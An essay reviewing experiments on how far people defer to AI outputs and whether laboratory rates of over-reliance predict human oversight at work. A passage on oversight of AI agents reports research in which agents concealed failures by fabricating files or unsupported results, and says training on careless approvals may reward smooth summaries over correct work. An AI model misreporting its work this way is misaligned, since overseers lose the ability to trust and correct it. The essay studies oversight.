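# Whether laboratory tests of deference to AI predict how people oversee it in real work

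## What a laboratory test of deference measures

Deference to AI means letting an AI output stand or adopting it, whether or not that is sensible. A person overrules the output by rejecting it or replacing it with their own decision. Many organisations that use AI keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect. For example, a clinician confirms a program's reading of a scan, or a caseworker signs off a risk score. This review protects people from a wrong output only if the reviewer overrules it.

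Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on whether people defer to AI, and participants repeatedly accept wrong outputs that they could have corrected. Researchers call this over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output, and automation bias is the broader tendency to use an automated output in place of one's own checking. The experiments are often short and easy, with one right answer per question. Whether their results hold for other people, tasks, measures and settings is a question of external validity. People could oversee AI worse in real work than the tests suggest, or better, or their oversight could vary so much that no single rate applies everywhere. Finding out which is true requires knowing what the tests measure.

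### One trial and its scores

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) uses a procedure common in the field. An online participant sees a photograph of a crowd, guesses how many people are in it, and answers again after seeing advice attributed to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images". In the last of the three experiments (1,500 participants in all), the advice was correct on half of the questions and exactly double the true number on the other half. The advice came from the researchers, not an algorithm. They took the true count from the publisher of the photographs and inflated it for the bad advice, so they knew on every trial whether the participant should follow the advice.

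Researchers call this sequence of guess, advice and second answer a judge-advisor system, with the participant as judge. In a shorter version, the participant sees the AI's output from the start and answers only once, so researchers can't tell whether the AI changed the participant's mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers, of which 20 used the longer version and four used the shorter one (some used both).

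The simplest score is the wrong-advice acceptance rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that people accept. Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions on which the AI is wrong. Before seeing the AI's answers, she gets 70 right and makes the same mistake as the AI on the other 30. She then switches to the AI's answer on 21 of the 70 and keeps the rest of her answers. Her acceptance rate is 51%, but she had already made 30 of those 51 errors before seeing the AI's answers.

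Her switch rate, the share of answers she changes after seeing the AI's, reflects this. She changed 21% of all her answers, or 30% of the ones on which she and the AI disagreed. Published switch rates can use either base, so it helps to check which one each uses before comparing them.

Some researchers also sort the trials by whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes, following an earlier scheme by Schemmer and colleagues. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice can keep her answer ("correct self-reliance") or give it up ("over-reliance"). If she starts out wrong and the advice is right, she can change to it ("correct AI reliance") or stick with her mistake. This definition of over-reliance is narrower than the one used here, which counts every wrong output accepted. In the example, the narrower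 definition would cover 21 cases instead of 51.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way, and experimenters use weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it fully. Suppose the photograph shows 200 people. The participant guesses 160, the advice is 400, and she settles on 220. She has moved 60 of a possible 240, which is a weight of 0.25. Her first guess was off by 40 and her second by 20, so she also became more accurate. Giving some weight to bad advice is therefore not always a mistake, and the measure shows how far a person moved but not whether the move helped. Bogert and colleagues found that participants gave the inflated advice less weight than the correct advice, by about 0.11 when it came from a crowd and by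 over 0.14 when it came from the supposed algorithm, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

The comparison with a crowd uses another standard method, in which the experimenter gives everyone the same advice and changes only its label. Half of the advice in these experiments was labeled "the average guess of 5000 other people", and the rest was attributed to an algorithm. In the first experiment, participants gave identical advice 0.11 more weight when it carried the algorithm label, and the difference was slightly larger on hard photographs. Other label experiments have found the opposite. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants reported more trust in online comments labeled "human" than in those labeled "AI". The two results do not strictly conflict, because reporting trust is a different outcome from changing an answer. A label comparison can show that people rely more on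 a supposed algorithm than on a supposed crowd, but not whether they rely on either too much.

### Missing an error and letting it pass

All of these scores run together two ways to fail. A person may not notice that the output is wrong, or may notice and let it stand anyway. If nobody overrules a wrong output without having noticed something, then:

acceptance rate = 1 − (share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors overruled)

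An overseer who notices 40% of an AI's errors and overrules all of those accepts 60% of the errors, as does one who notices 80% and overrules half of those. An overseer who misses errors probably needs a better display, more knowledge or more time to look. These may not help much if she notices errors but accepts them anyway. She could lack the authority to overrule the AI, want to avoid the effort of redoing the work, or doubt her own judgement.

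Raees and Papangelis use Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then to act on that judgment. Most experiments record only the final act. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws a related distinction between trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, and reliance, which is acting on their advice. It cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. An acceptance rate does not distinguish those people from people who had no reservations.

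To distinguish the two failures, an experimenter has to collect more than participants' answers. She can log whether they redo the work, ask how confident they are, or ask at the end whether anything seemed off. All three measures are imperfect. Asking about confidence on every trial may itself prompt people to check, and a question at the end depends on their memory and willingness to complain.

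### Why the tasks are easy, and when deferring is sensible

Easy tasks help experimenters distinguish deference from ignorance. If a participant could not have found the right answer, accepting a wrong one may show only that she did not know it. A fully specified task, which puts everything needed to find the one right answer on the screen, makes that explanation much less likely. It also lets the experimenter mark each output right or wrong without dispute. Participants for easy tasks are also cheap to recruit. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 papers used lay people or crowd workers, with about 309 participants on average, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

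There is a price. Making the task easy also settles, in advance, whether deferring is a good idea.

Take a question with two options and an AI that is right 80% of the time. A person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it. Exactly one of them must be right, and if their errors are independent the chances are these:

- AI right, person wrong: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24
- person right, AI wrong: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14

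Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. Only the AI is right in 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% of cases, and only the person is right in 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%. They therefore disagree in 38% of cases, and the AI is right in 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% of those, so the person should defer unless she has a special reason to be confident in a particular case. If the task is easier for her and she is right 95% of the time, only the AI is right in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of cases, and only she is right in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. The AI is then right in only 0.04 / 0.23 = 17% of disagreements, so deferring would be a mistake.

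The tipping point is where the person and the AI are equally accurate. Otherwise, the more accurate of the two is right more often when they disagree, even if their errors are correlated. This is because the share of cases where only the AI is right, minus the share where only the person is right, always equals the AI's accuracy minus the person's (here 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10). Correlated errors change only how lopsided the disagreements are.

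If both people defer every time, both have a wrong-advice acceptance rate of 100%. The weaker judge raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%, and if she cannot tell good outputs from bad, she could not have done better. The stronger judge loses 15 percentage points of accuracy. An acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the person and the AI each are alone. When "over-reliance" means accepting a wrong output, it describes a single case and does not show that the person followed a bad policy.

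Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They call it over-reliance only when the person's overall rate is higher than that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. They divide the person's shortfall in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

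The 70% judge shows how much the choice of cases can matter. In 100 disagreements, the AI is right about 63 times. If she follows it in 63 of them picked at random, she is right about 53 times, compared with 63 if she always follows it. If something in the material let her pick out exactly the 63 cases in which the AI was right, she would be right all 100 times while deferring just as often as when she picked at random. This also explains a puzzle that Guo and colleagues note in the literature. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should defer more, yet by the usual count the loss comes from people accepting wrong outputs. Both can be true if people defer at a reasonable overall rate but choose their cases badly.

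### The calculator that lies

The clearest example of an easy task in this literature uses a calculator rather than AI. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave 482 American undergraduates maths problems and an on-screen calculator across three studies. For 362 of the students, the researchers rigged the calculator to work properly on the first two problems and display wrong answers on the third and fifth. Students had no time limit and thought they were testing a tutoring program.

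In Study 1, the rigged calculator added 15% to the correct answers. A student who entered 1994 − 1942 saw 60 instead of 52, and one who divided 6,766 by 12 saw 648 instead of about 564. In some versions, the subtraction was for finding a grandmother's age. Study 2 raised the addition to 120%, so the grandmother's age came out as 114. It also included two errors that broke basic rules of arithmetic. The calculator gave a negative answer for −9 × −7 and gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with a prize for good performance. The researchers counted a student as suspicious on a problem if she retyped the calculation or entered the correct answer instead of the calculator's.

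| Problem | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (as Study 2, with a prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, sign reversed | not used | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, 3 added | not used | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The figures cover only students who used the calculator on that problem. The paper prints 52.21% and 38.30% for the top two entries in the last column, but these do not match its counts, so the percentages here come from the counts.

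So most students let a moderate error through, and whether they caught an absurd one depended heavily on the problem. In pilot tests of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% additions, only 120% raised suspicion substantially. When the researchers compared the studies, the larger error made a clear difference only for students given concrete problems, such as one about a grandmother or a tuition bill. A bare subtraction that came out at 114 did not raise the same suspicion. Students with better number skills were also more likely to become suspicious, though they used the calculator as readily as everyone else.

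The first column counts a student who retyped the sum as suspicious, but the rigged calculator repeated its error, and she may well have submitted the wrong answer anyway. This means that 79% and 93% are not quite the rates at which students accepted wrong advice. The share who correctly overruled the calculator can be no higher than the figures in the table, and was perhaps a good deal lower. The measure mixes noticing an error with overruling it, as described above. The students' reports at the end do not settle the matter. In Study 1, only four of the 120 students with a rigged calculator mentioned any suspicion, but the researchers had asked only for general feedback. In Study 2, 47 of 120 did.

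Ordinary calculators are almost never wrong, so by the arithmetic of the previous section, a student who disagrees with one should normally suspect her own reasoning or typing. The study measures this sensible habit in a situation that the researchers designed to make it fail. The habit doesn't excuse accepting that a grandmother is 114, though, since anyone who looked at the number knew enough to reject it.

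In Study 3, the top 15% of performers entered a draw for twelve $5 gift cards. LaCour and colleagues report that this prize raised scores on the other maths questions but did not increase suspicion, and they conclude that a lack of motivation does not explain the results. The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because they compared two separate studies instead of randomly assigning students to prize or no prize, and the prize was worth about 50 cents per student on average. Suspicion also fell on the two easier problems in the table and rose on the two harder ones, doubling on the division problem, although the overall difference between Studies 2 and 3 on the two main problems was not statistically significant.

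Money had a larger effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. Participants with access to the advice almost stopped saying that they did not know. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than participants without AI but got fewer right, so some must have dropped correct answers that they already had or could have reached. Payment for accuracy partly reversed this, and the paper concludes that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. The two results may differ because money gets people to act on doubts they already have but does little for people who have not noticed anything odd. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in their tasks, payments and designs.

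### What has to carry over

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide the question of whether a finding generalises into four parts: the people studied (populations), what was done to them (treatments), what was measured (outcomes) and the setting (contexts). The calculator study differs from real work in all four.

The participants were undergraduates working for course credit. Numeracy predicted suspicion, so the result would presumably be different among payroll staff. This gap is the easiest to correct for, because numeracy varied among the students and an analyst could reweight the results towards the more numerate ones.

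In the experiment, a familiar tool gave participants a wrong number without explanation. An AI system may give a paragraph of reasons with its answer, and its users may not have a clear idea of how often it is wrong.

The experiment recorded whether people retyped a sum or corrected it, but someone responsible for a safeguard wants to know how many wrong outputs take effect, which happens later. Other experiments are even less direct and ask people how much they trust the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such self-reports correlated only moderately with following the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation in it.

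No student was in a hurry, accountable for the result, or had already worked through a great many problems that month. Real work may also involve errors that are rare and hard to see, or decisions with no single right answer. Reweighting the data cannot correct for these differences, because a study in which nobody worked under pressure has no data on what pressure does.

How much these gaps matter depends on what one wants to apply from the laboratory to real work. Rates are the hardest to apply, because any of the four gaps can change them. A hospital needs a rate if it wants to know what share of wrong outputs will get past its staff. A designer choosing between two displays needs only the direction of an effect, which is whether one display leads people to catch more errors than the other. Directions can also fail to carry over, even from one laboratory to another. Bogert and colleagues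 found that harder questions increased people's preference for an algorithm's advice over a crowd's, and they note that earlier experiments had found no effect of difficulty, or the reverse.

A mechanism explains why an effect occurs, and it can hold in settings where the rates and even the direction of the effect differ. The calculator results suggest a mechanism in which people catch an error when the output contradicts something they already know. If so, an experienced nurse should stop at an impossible dose that a student would let through, but could miss a wrong dose that is plausible. If nobody on the ward knows roughly what a quantity should be, a larger error might be no easier to catch.

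## The case that real oversight is worse than the tests suggest

A hospital can't expect a laboratory's acceptance rate to hold on its wards, but the rate might still tell it the least it should worry about. The argument for this has four premises:

1. In experiments, people accept many wrong AI outputs even when they are alert, have plenty of time, can check the answer and sometimes earn money for being right.
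2. People who oversee AI at work often lack some of these advantages.
3. Losing an advantage leads people to accept more wrong outputs, or at least no fewer.
4. Nothing else about real work leads people to accept fewer.

If all of this is true, real overseers let through at least as large a share of wrong outputs as laboratory participants do. Most of the students with the rigged calculator let a 15% error through even though they had no time limit, so a payroll clerk at the end of a long day should do worse.

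### What overseers at work lack

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that working conditions undermine oversight of AI agents, a position they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". AI agents are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, without a person directing each one.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight suffers partly because of workload. The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, trying to get her own work done. She has to judge whether each step is correct and safe, remember what the agent has already done, and foresee what could go wrong, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. It keeps asking for her approval, and after a while she stops looking closely at what she approves. The agent's account of its work may also be false. They cite research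 in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or reporting unsupported results. Participants in a fully specified laboratory task don't need such an account to catch an error.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also expect this to happen to people who oversee AI agents. They add that the agents could make matters worse, because developers often train AI systems on users' approvals. If inattentive overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth summaries over correct work.

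This position paper contains no new measurements of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues rely on other people's experiments and on developers' accounts of their own waning attention, and they do not compare working overseers with laboratory participants. Their evidence is good support for the claim that overseers lack advantages, but it doesn't show how many more errors get through as a result.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the task is running. This is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, though it may still happen.

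### Accepting answers that people could check

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested people on puzzles they could check by working through them. It used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

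The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Shaw and Nave gave 238 of them a chatbot running GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale. These participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for herself.

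The 79.8% figure covers only the questions on which participants opened the chat. Across all the questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, participants consulted it and followed it on about 42% (0.528 × 0.798). Many of them would also have been wrong without it, since participants who had no chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right and presumably made many of the same tempting errors.

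Accuracy is a better guide to the harm. Participants with the chatbot got 31.5% right when it was set to give wrong answers, about 14 percentage points below the group without it. When it was set to give right answers, they got 71.0%. The chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

### Adding pay and taking away time

In another experiment, with 450 online participants, Shaw and Nave paid some people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. They rejected 42.3%, compared with 20.0% for those who got neither the payments nor the feedback.

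Pay and feedback may have made people better at the puzzles without making them more resistant to the chatbot. Everyone in this experiment answered one question without the chatbot. The group with pay and feedback got 64.2% right on that question and 45.5% right on questions where the chatbot was wrong. The other group got 42.4% and 30.7%. In both groups, the faulty chatbot reduced correct answers by more than a quarter. However, one unaided question per person is a weak baseline. The researchers also always combined pay with feedback, so nobody can tell which helped. If it was mostly the feedback, overseers who rarely learn how their approvals turned out will miss most of the benefit.

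The experiment on time pressure gives the lower-bound argument less support. Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants 30 seconds per question and let the rest take as long as they liked. The hurried group followed 72.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, and the unhurried group followed 74.6%. An analysis that pools all three experiments implies that time pressure raised this rate by about four points, but neither change is large.

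Hurry did lower accuracy on the question without the chatbot, from 46.9% to 32.6%. In the pooled analysis, hurried people who rejected a wrong answer also often replaced it with another wrong one. Rejecting the wrong answer is enough if an overseer only has to stop bad outputs, but not if she has to supply the correct decision herself.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied pay using questions that participants could not work out. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

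In the first two experiments, with no payment for accuracy, people without the AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. In the other three, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 reminded them of this before every question, and Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically.

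| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 3, people with the AI answered wrongly 87% of the time when unpaid and 76% when paid. Paid participants without the AI answered wrongly 32% of the time. Under the payment rule, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for those without it.

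Payment raised the accuracy of people with the AI by five to seven points. In Studies 3 and 4 it did not help people without the AI, so it probably worked by getting participants to disregard the AI's answer. Paid participants also asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.5 of six questions in Study 3 instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

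In Study 2, the only one to measure confidence, payment hardly changed participants' confidence when the AI was available. On a scale from 0 to 100, unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Paid participants averaged 37.7 without it and 73.5 with it.

### When a mistake would kill someone

A few cents may be too little to make anyone careful. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes feel grave. Participants played the operator of an armed drone and saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, they chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never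 learned whether they had been right.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people in a laboratory) and 67.3% in the second (423 people online). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The robot's advice was random and therefore sometimes right, so the reversal rates don't measure how often people accepted wrong advice. But the drop in accuracy shows that following the advice did harm overall.

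Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. Before it began, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Participants were also more reluctant to change their minds after identifying a target as an ally than after identifying one as an enemy.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people in combat, policing or medical triage may be even more inclined to trust a machine, because such situations increase their wish to act effectively and connect with teammates. If so, real stakes would make oversight worse. The researchers did not test this, and they describe their task as not particularly stressful and unlike real military procedures.

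*Raising the Stakes* (2025) offers some indirect support. Participants who faced higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to give up more of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. This was only a trend, so it is weak evidence that higher stakes do harm, but it does count against assuming that people who care more and think longer will catch more errors.

### Whether laboratory rates are a lower bound

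The calculator problems were easy, at least for a student who paused to estimate the answer. The three newer sets of experiments used harder tasks:

| | Right without AI | Could participants check? | Stakes | AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 46% in the first experiment | yes, by working through the puzzle | none, or 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer | about half wrong |
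| Marcoccia and colleagues | about 28% | only by looking elsewhere | none, or 10 cents per answer | almost all wrong |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 65% to 72%, where guessing gives 50% | no | grave but simulated | random |

The puzzles and film questions were low in stakes but not easy. The drone task was hard too, and Holbrook's team deliberately made it "doable but hard", according to *Study* (2024), UC Merced's account of the research. The argument assumes that participants had the means to check the AI. So only Shaw and Nave's participants clearly fit it, and more than half of their unaided answers were wrong. Some participants may also have thought film trivia was not worth checking.

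Many participants also had good reason to defer. Whether delegating is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe at the time. Someone who can answer 28% of the questions should prefer any source that is right more often than that, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked the questions because the AI failed on them. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed the AI cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because it was usually wrong. But when they tried several stronger models, those models were often right on all but the hardest questions. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

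The drone task has a similar problem. Participants in the online experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale, and had little chance to discover otherwise. If a robot is right 90% of the time and a person 72% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about four of 12 trials. The random robot disagreed on about six. Few people would notice the difference, especially if they weren't told which answers were correct.

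How often people accept errors also depends on which errors they see. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the wrong answers that people find tempting. Errors at work may be more obvious, in which case overseers should catch more of them, or they may be much harder to see. The size of the error also mattered in the calculator study, at least on some problems. The acceptance rate for one set of errors is therefore not a minimum for another set.

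Real overseers may also have advantages that participants lack, such as training. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When the AI gave only its answer, the over-reliance rate was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for online workers. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors were probably not just better at the task. The difference in over-reliance disappeared when the AI gave written reasons without highlighting the relevant text. Experience seems to reduce acceptance somewhat, but the tutors still accepted most of the wrong answers.

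Working with a system for longer could make people more or less likely to accept its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians, and their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths. Of the 41 cadets with a robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Roughly a fifth of all the cadets had already chosen the recommended option before hearing the advice, so those who kept their answer did not necessarily resist it. The dilemma has no right answer, so these figures measure the adviser's influence, not how many errors the cadets would accept.

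The lower-bound argument is therefore safe only when the laboratory and the workplace differ in few ways. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that if the same people do the same task with the same AI errors but lose their pay and feedback, they will reject about half as many wrong answers. Going from a test of online volunteers to radiologists in a hospital changes the people, the task and the errors, so the hospital's acceptance rate could be higher or lower than the laboratory's.

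## The case that the tests exaggerate deference

Critics of the lower-bound argument reject its assumption that nothing about real work leads people to accept fewer wrong outputs. Many participants in these experiments are crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform. They have no training in the task, nothing happens to anyone if they get it wrong, and they may answer 50 similar questions in a row. A professional has often done the work for years and is accountable for the result. On this view, a laboratory rate is closer to the most deference one should expect at work than to the least.

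The best argument for this is that professionals can draw on knowledge that is not on the screen, which a fully specified laboratory task rules out. A caseworker who reviews a risk score may have visited the family last week. If the program rates the family as low risk but she saw a frightened child, she has a reason to overrule it that no online participant could have. The calculator experiments suggested that people catch an error when it contradicts something they already know, and professionals know more about their cases than participants know about theirs. Fully specifying a task makes the answers easy to mark, but it may also remove the main way professionals catch mistakes.

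In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues review research on how people use AI advice and argue that this research largely fails to reproduce realistic decisions.

### Pay and long series of questions

Researchers often try to make up for low stakes with money. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that crowd workers made with AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results. Most gave no reason for the amounts they chose.

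In one of the papers, participants earned $2.50 plus 5 cents for each review they labelled correctly. Suppose a participant can spend 30 seconds checking the AI's label, and that this raises her chance of being right by 20 percentage points. Each check earns her an extra cent on average, or $1.20 an hour. Participants in another paper earned $12 an hour. Someone who does such studies for the money should accept the label and move on, so her doing so is weak evidence of how she would act if a mistake mattered.

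The few experiments that varied payment had mixed results. Kaur and colleagues cite one that found an effect of rewards on over-reliance and another in which varying the stakes within a small range did not change how much people trusted a model. Those experiments differed in their tasks and measures. Payment reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Marcoccia's experiments, and in Shaw and Nave's when it came with feedback, so low pay probably inflates laboratory rates of deference somewhat. But few employers pay by the correct decision either, and a salaried reviewer with a queue of cases to clear has much the same reason to hurry as a crowd worker.

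Long series of questions could also inflate the measured rates of deference, if people get bored and stop checking. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), noted that experiments reporting over-reliance commonly gave each participant between 20 and 50 tasks. They tested the idea on 47 people recruited through university mailing lists and a website for survey volunteers. Each person read 50 short biographies and chose each subject's occupation from five options. A simple statistical classifier's prediction appeared above each biography, and it was wrong exactly once in every block of five. Everyone received a €10 voucher, and the most accurate could win another €5.

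Some participants did all 50 biographies in one session. The rest did ten sessions of five on their phones, at least an hour apart. In both groups, some people also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction.

Over-reliance rose during the series by about 1.5 percentage points per block in three of the four conditions, or about 13 points between the first block and the last. In the single session, the average time people spent on each biography also fell, from about 24 seconds to about 10. We would expect both changes if long experiments wear people down.

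However, splitting the work into short sessions brought no clear improvement. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' overall rates of over-reliance between one session and ten. When they compared the rates in each block, they found more over-reliance in the group with ten sessions. This is weak evidence, because each condition had only about 12 people, and two or three unusually trusting ones could have raised the rate in every block. Over-reliance fell slightly over time only in the group with short sessions and no highlighted words, but that group was also small. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the split may not have made the work less tiring. The study therefore doesn't show whether long series cause over-reliance or whether people come to trust an AI as they use it. If trust grows with use, over-reliance should also grow at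 work.

The figures do suggest a limit on how much a test's length could matter. Participants accepted about 46% of the wrong predictions at the start of the single session and about 53% on average over the whole series. If boredom caused the entire rise, a five-question test would have found an acceptance rate about seven points lower.

The rise may not have been a mistake. A rough calculation from the study's trend lines suggests that people who did one session without highlighted words also accepted more of the correct predictions as they went on, from about 78% to about 88%. Correct predictions were four times as common as wrong ones, so deferring more probably gained these participants more right answers than it lost them.

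### Experts doing their own work

The survey by Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, gives the opposite view its most direct support. Explainable AI gives reasons for its outputs or shows how it reached them, and experiments with it disagree about whether people show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche sorted the experiments by who took part and found a pattern:

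| Participants | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, on a task in which they had no stake | 5 | 0 |
| Experts, on a task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts, on their own kind of task | 3 (much weaker evidence) | 4 |

Much of the automation bias in earlier studies may have come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Expertise alone seems to offer little protection. In one example, people with medical training still showed the bias when they labelled medical articles by topic, a task that was not part of their work.

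This is very little evidence, though. Ziadeh and Knoche say that nine studies found automation bias, but their groups add up to ten, so the pattern rests on 13 or 14 studies. Only seven of them tested experts on their own kind of task. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, for example whether a defendant would reoffend. Such questions are harder, so task difficulty could explain part of the difference between experts and crowd workers. Counting studies also doesn't show how many wrong outputs the experts accepted, and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect.

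A better comparison gives both groups the same task and the same AI. *AI Knows Best?* did this in an experiment with tutors and online workers, and the tutors had only a small advantage.

Other skilled people have done much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. The teams chose AI partners from 16 systems that ran on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI partners' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving its final answer. The paper reports under-reliance of 3.9%, where a team that started out wrong failed to adopt a correct AI answer, and over-reliance of 1.7%, where a team gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. These players, who knew their subject and wanted to win, made more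 mistakes by ignoring the AI than by following it.

The 1.7% is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's acceptance rates because it leaves out teams that started with a wrong answer and kept it because an AI agreed with them. The players also discussed each question and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's answers. This procedure, which researchers call deciding first, could have reduced deference whether or not the players were experts.

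Some of the under-reliance on one AI was also deference to another. When one AI partner repeated a team's wrong answer, the team's rate of under-reliance on correct advice from another rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, but the team also failed to correct a wrong AI output, so its decision counts as over-reliance on the AI that gave it.

The players were slower to restrain the AI when it acted without them. On other questions, an AI partner could answer on the team's behalf unless the team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their partners than they would have by leaving them on. Yet 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best moment, which the researchers identified in hindsight. By then, the AI might already have lost the team points.

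### Distrust of algorithms

Psychologists call people's reluctance to use an algorithm that makes better judgements than people do algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, summarise their 2015 experiments, which found that this reluctance is especially strong after people see the algorithm make a mistake, even if they have also seen that it makes smaller mistakes than humans. They also cite a 2007 survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. If professionals react to AI in this way, laboratory tests that find heavy deference could exaggerate how much people defer to AI at work.

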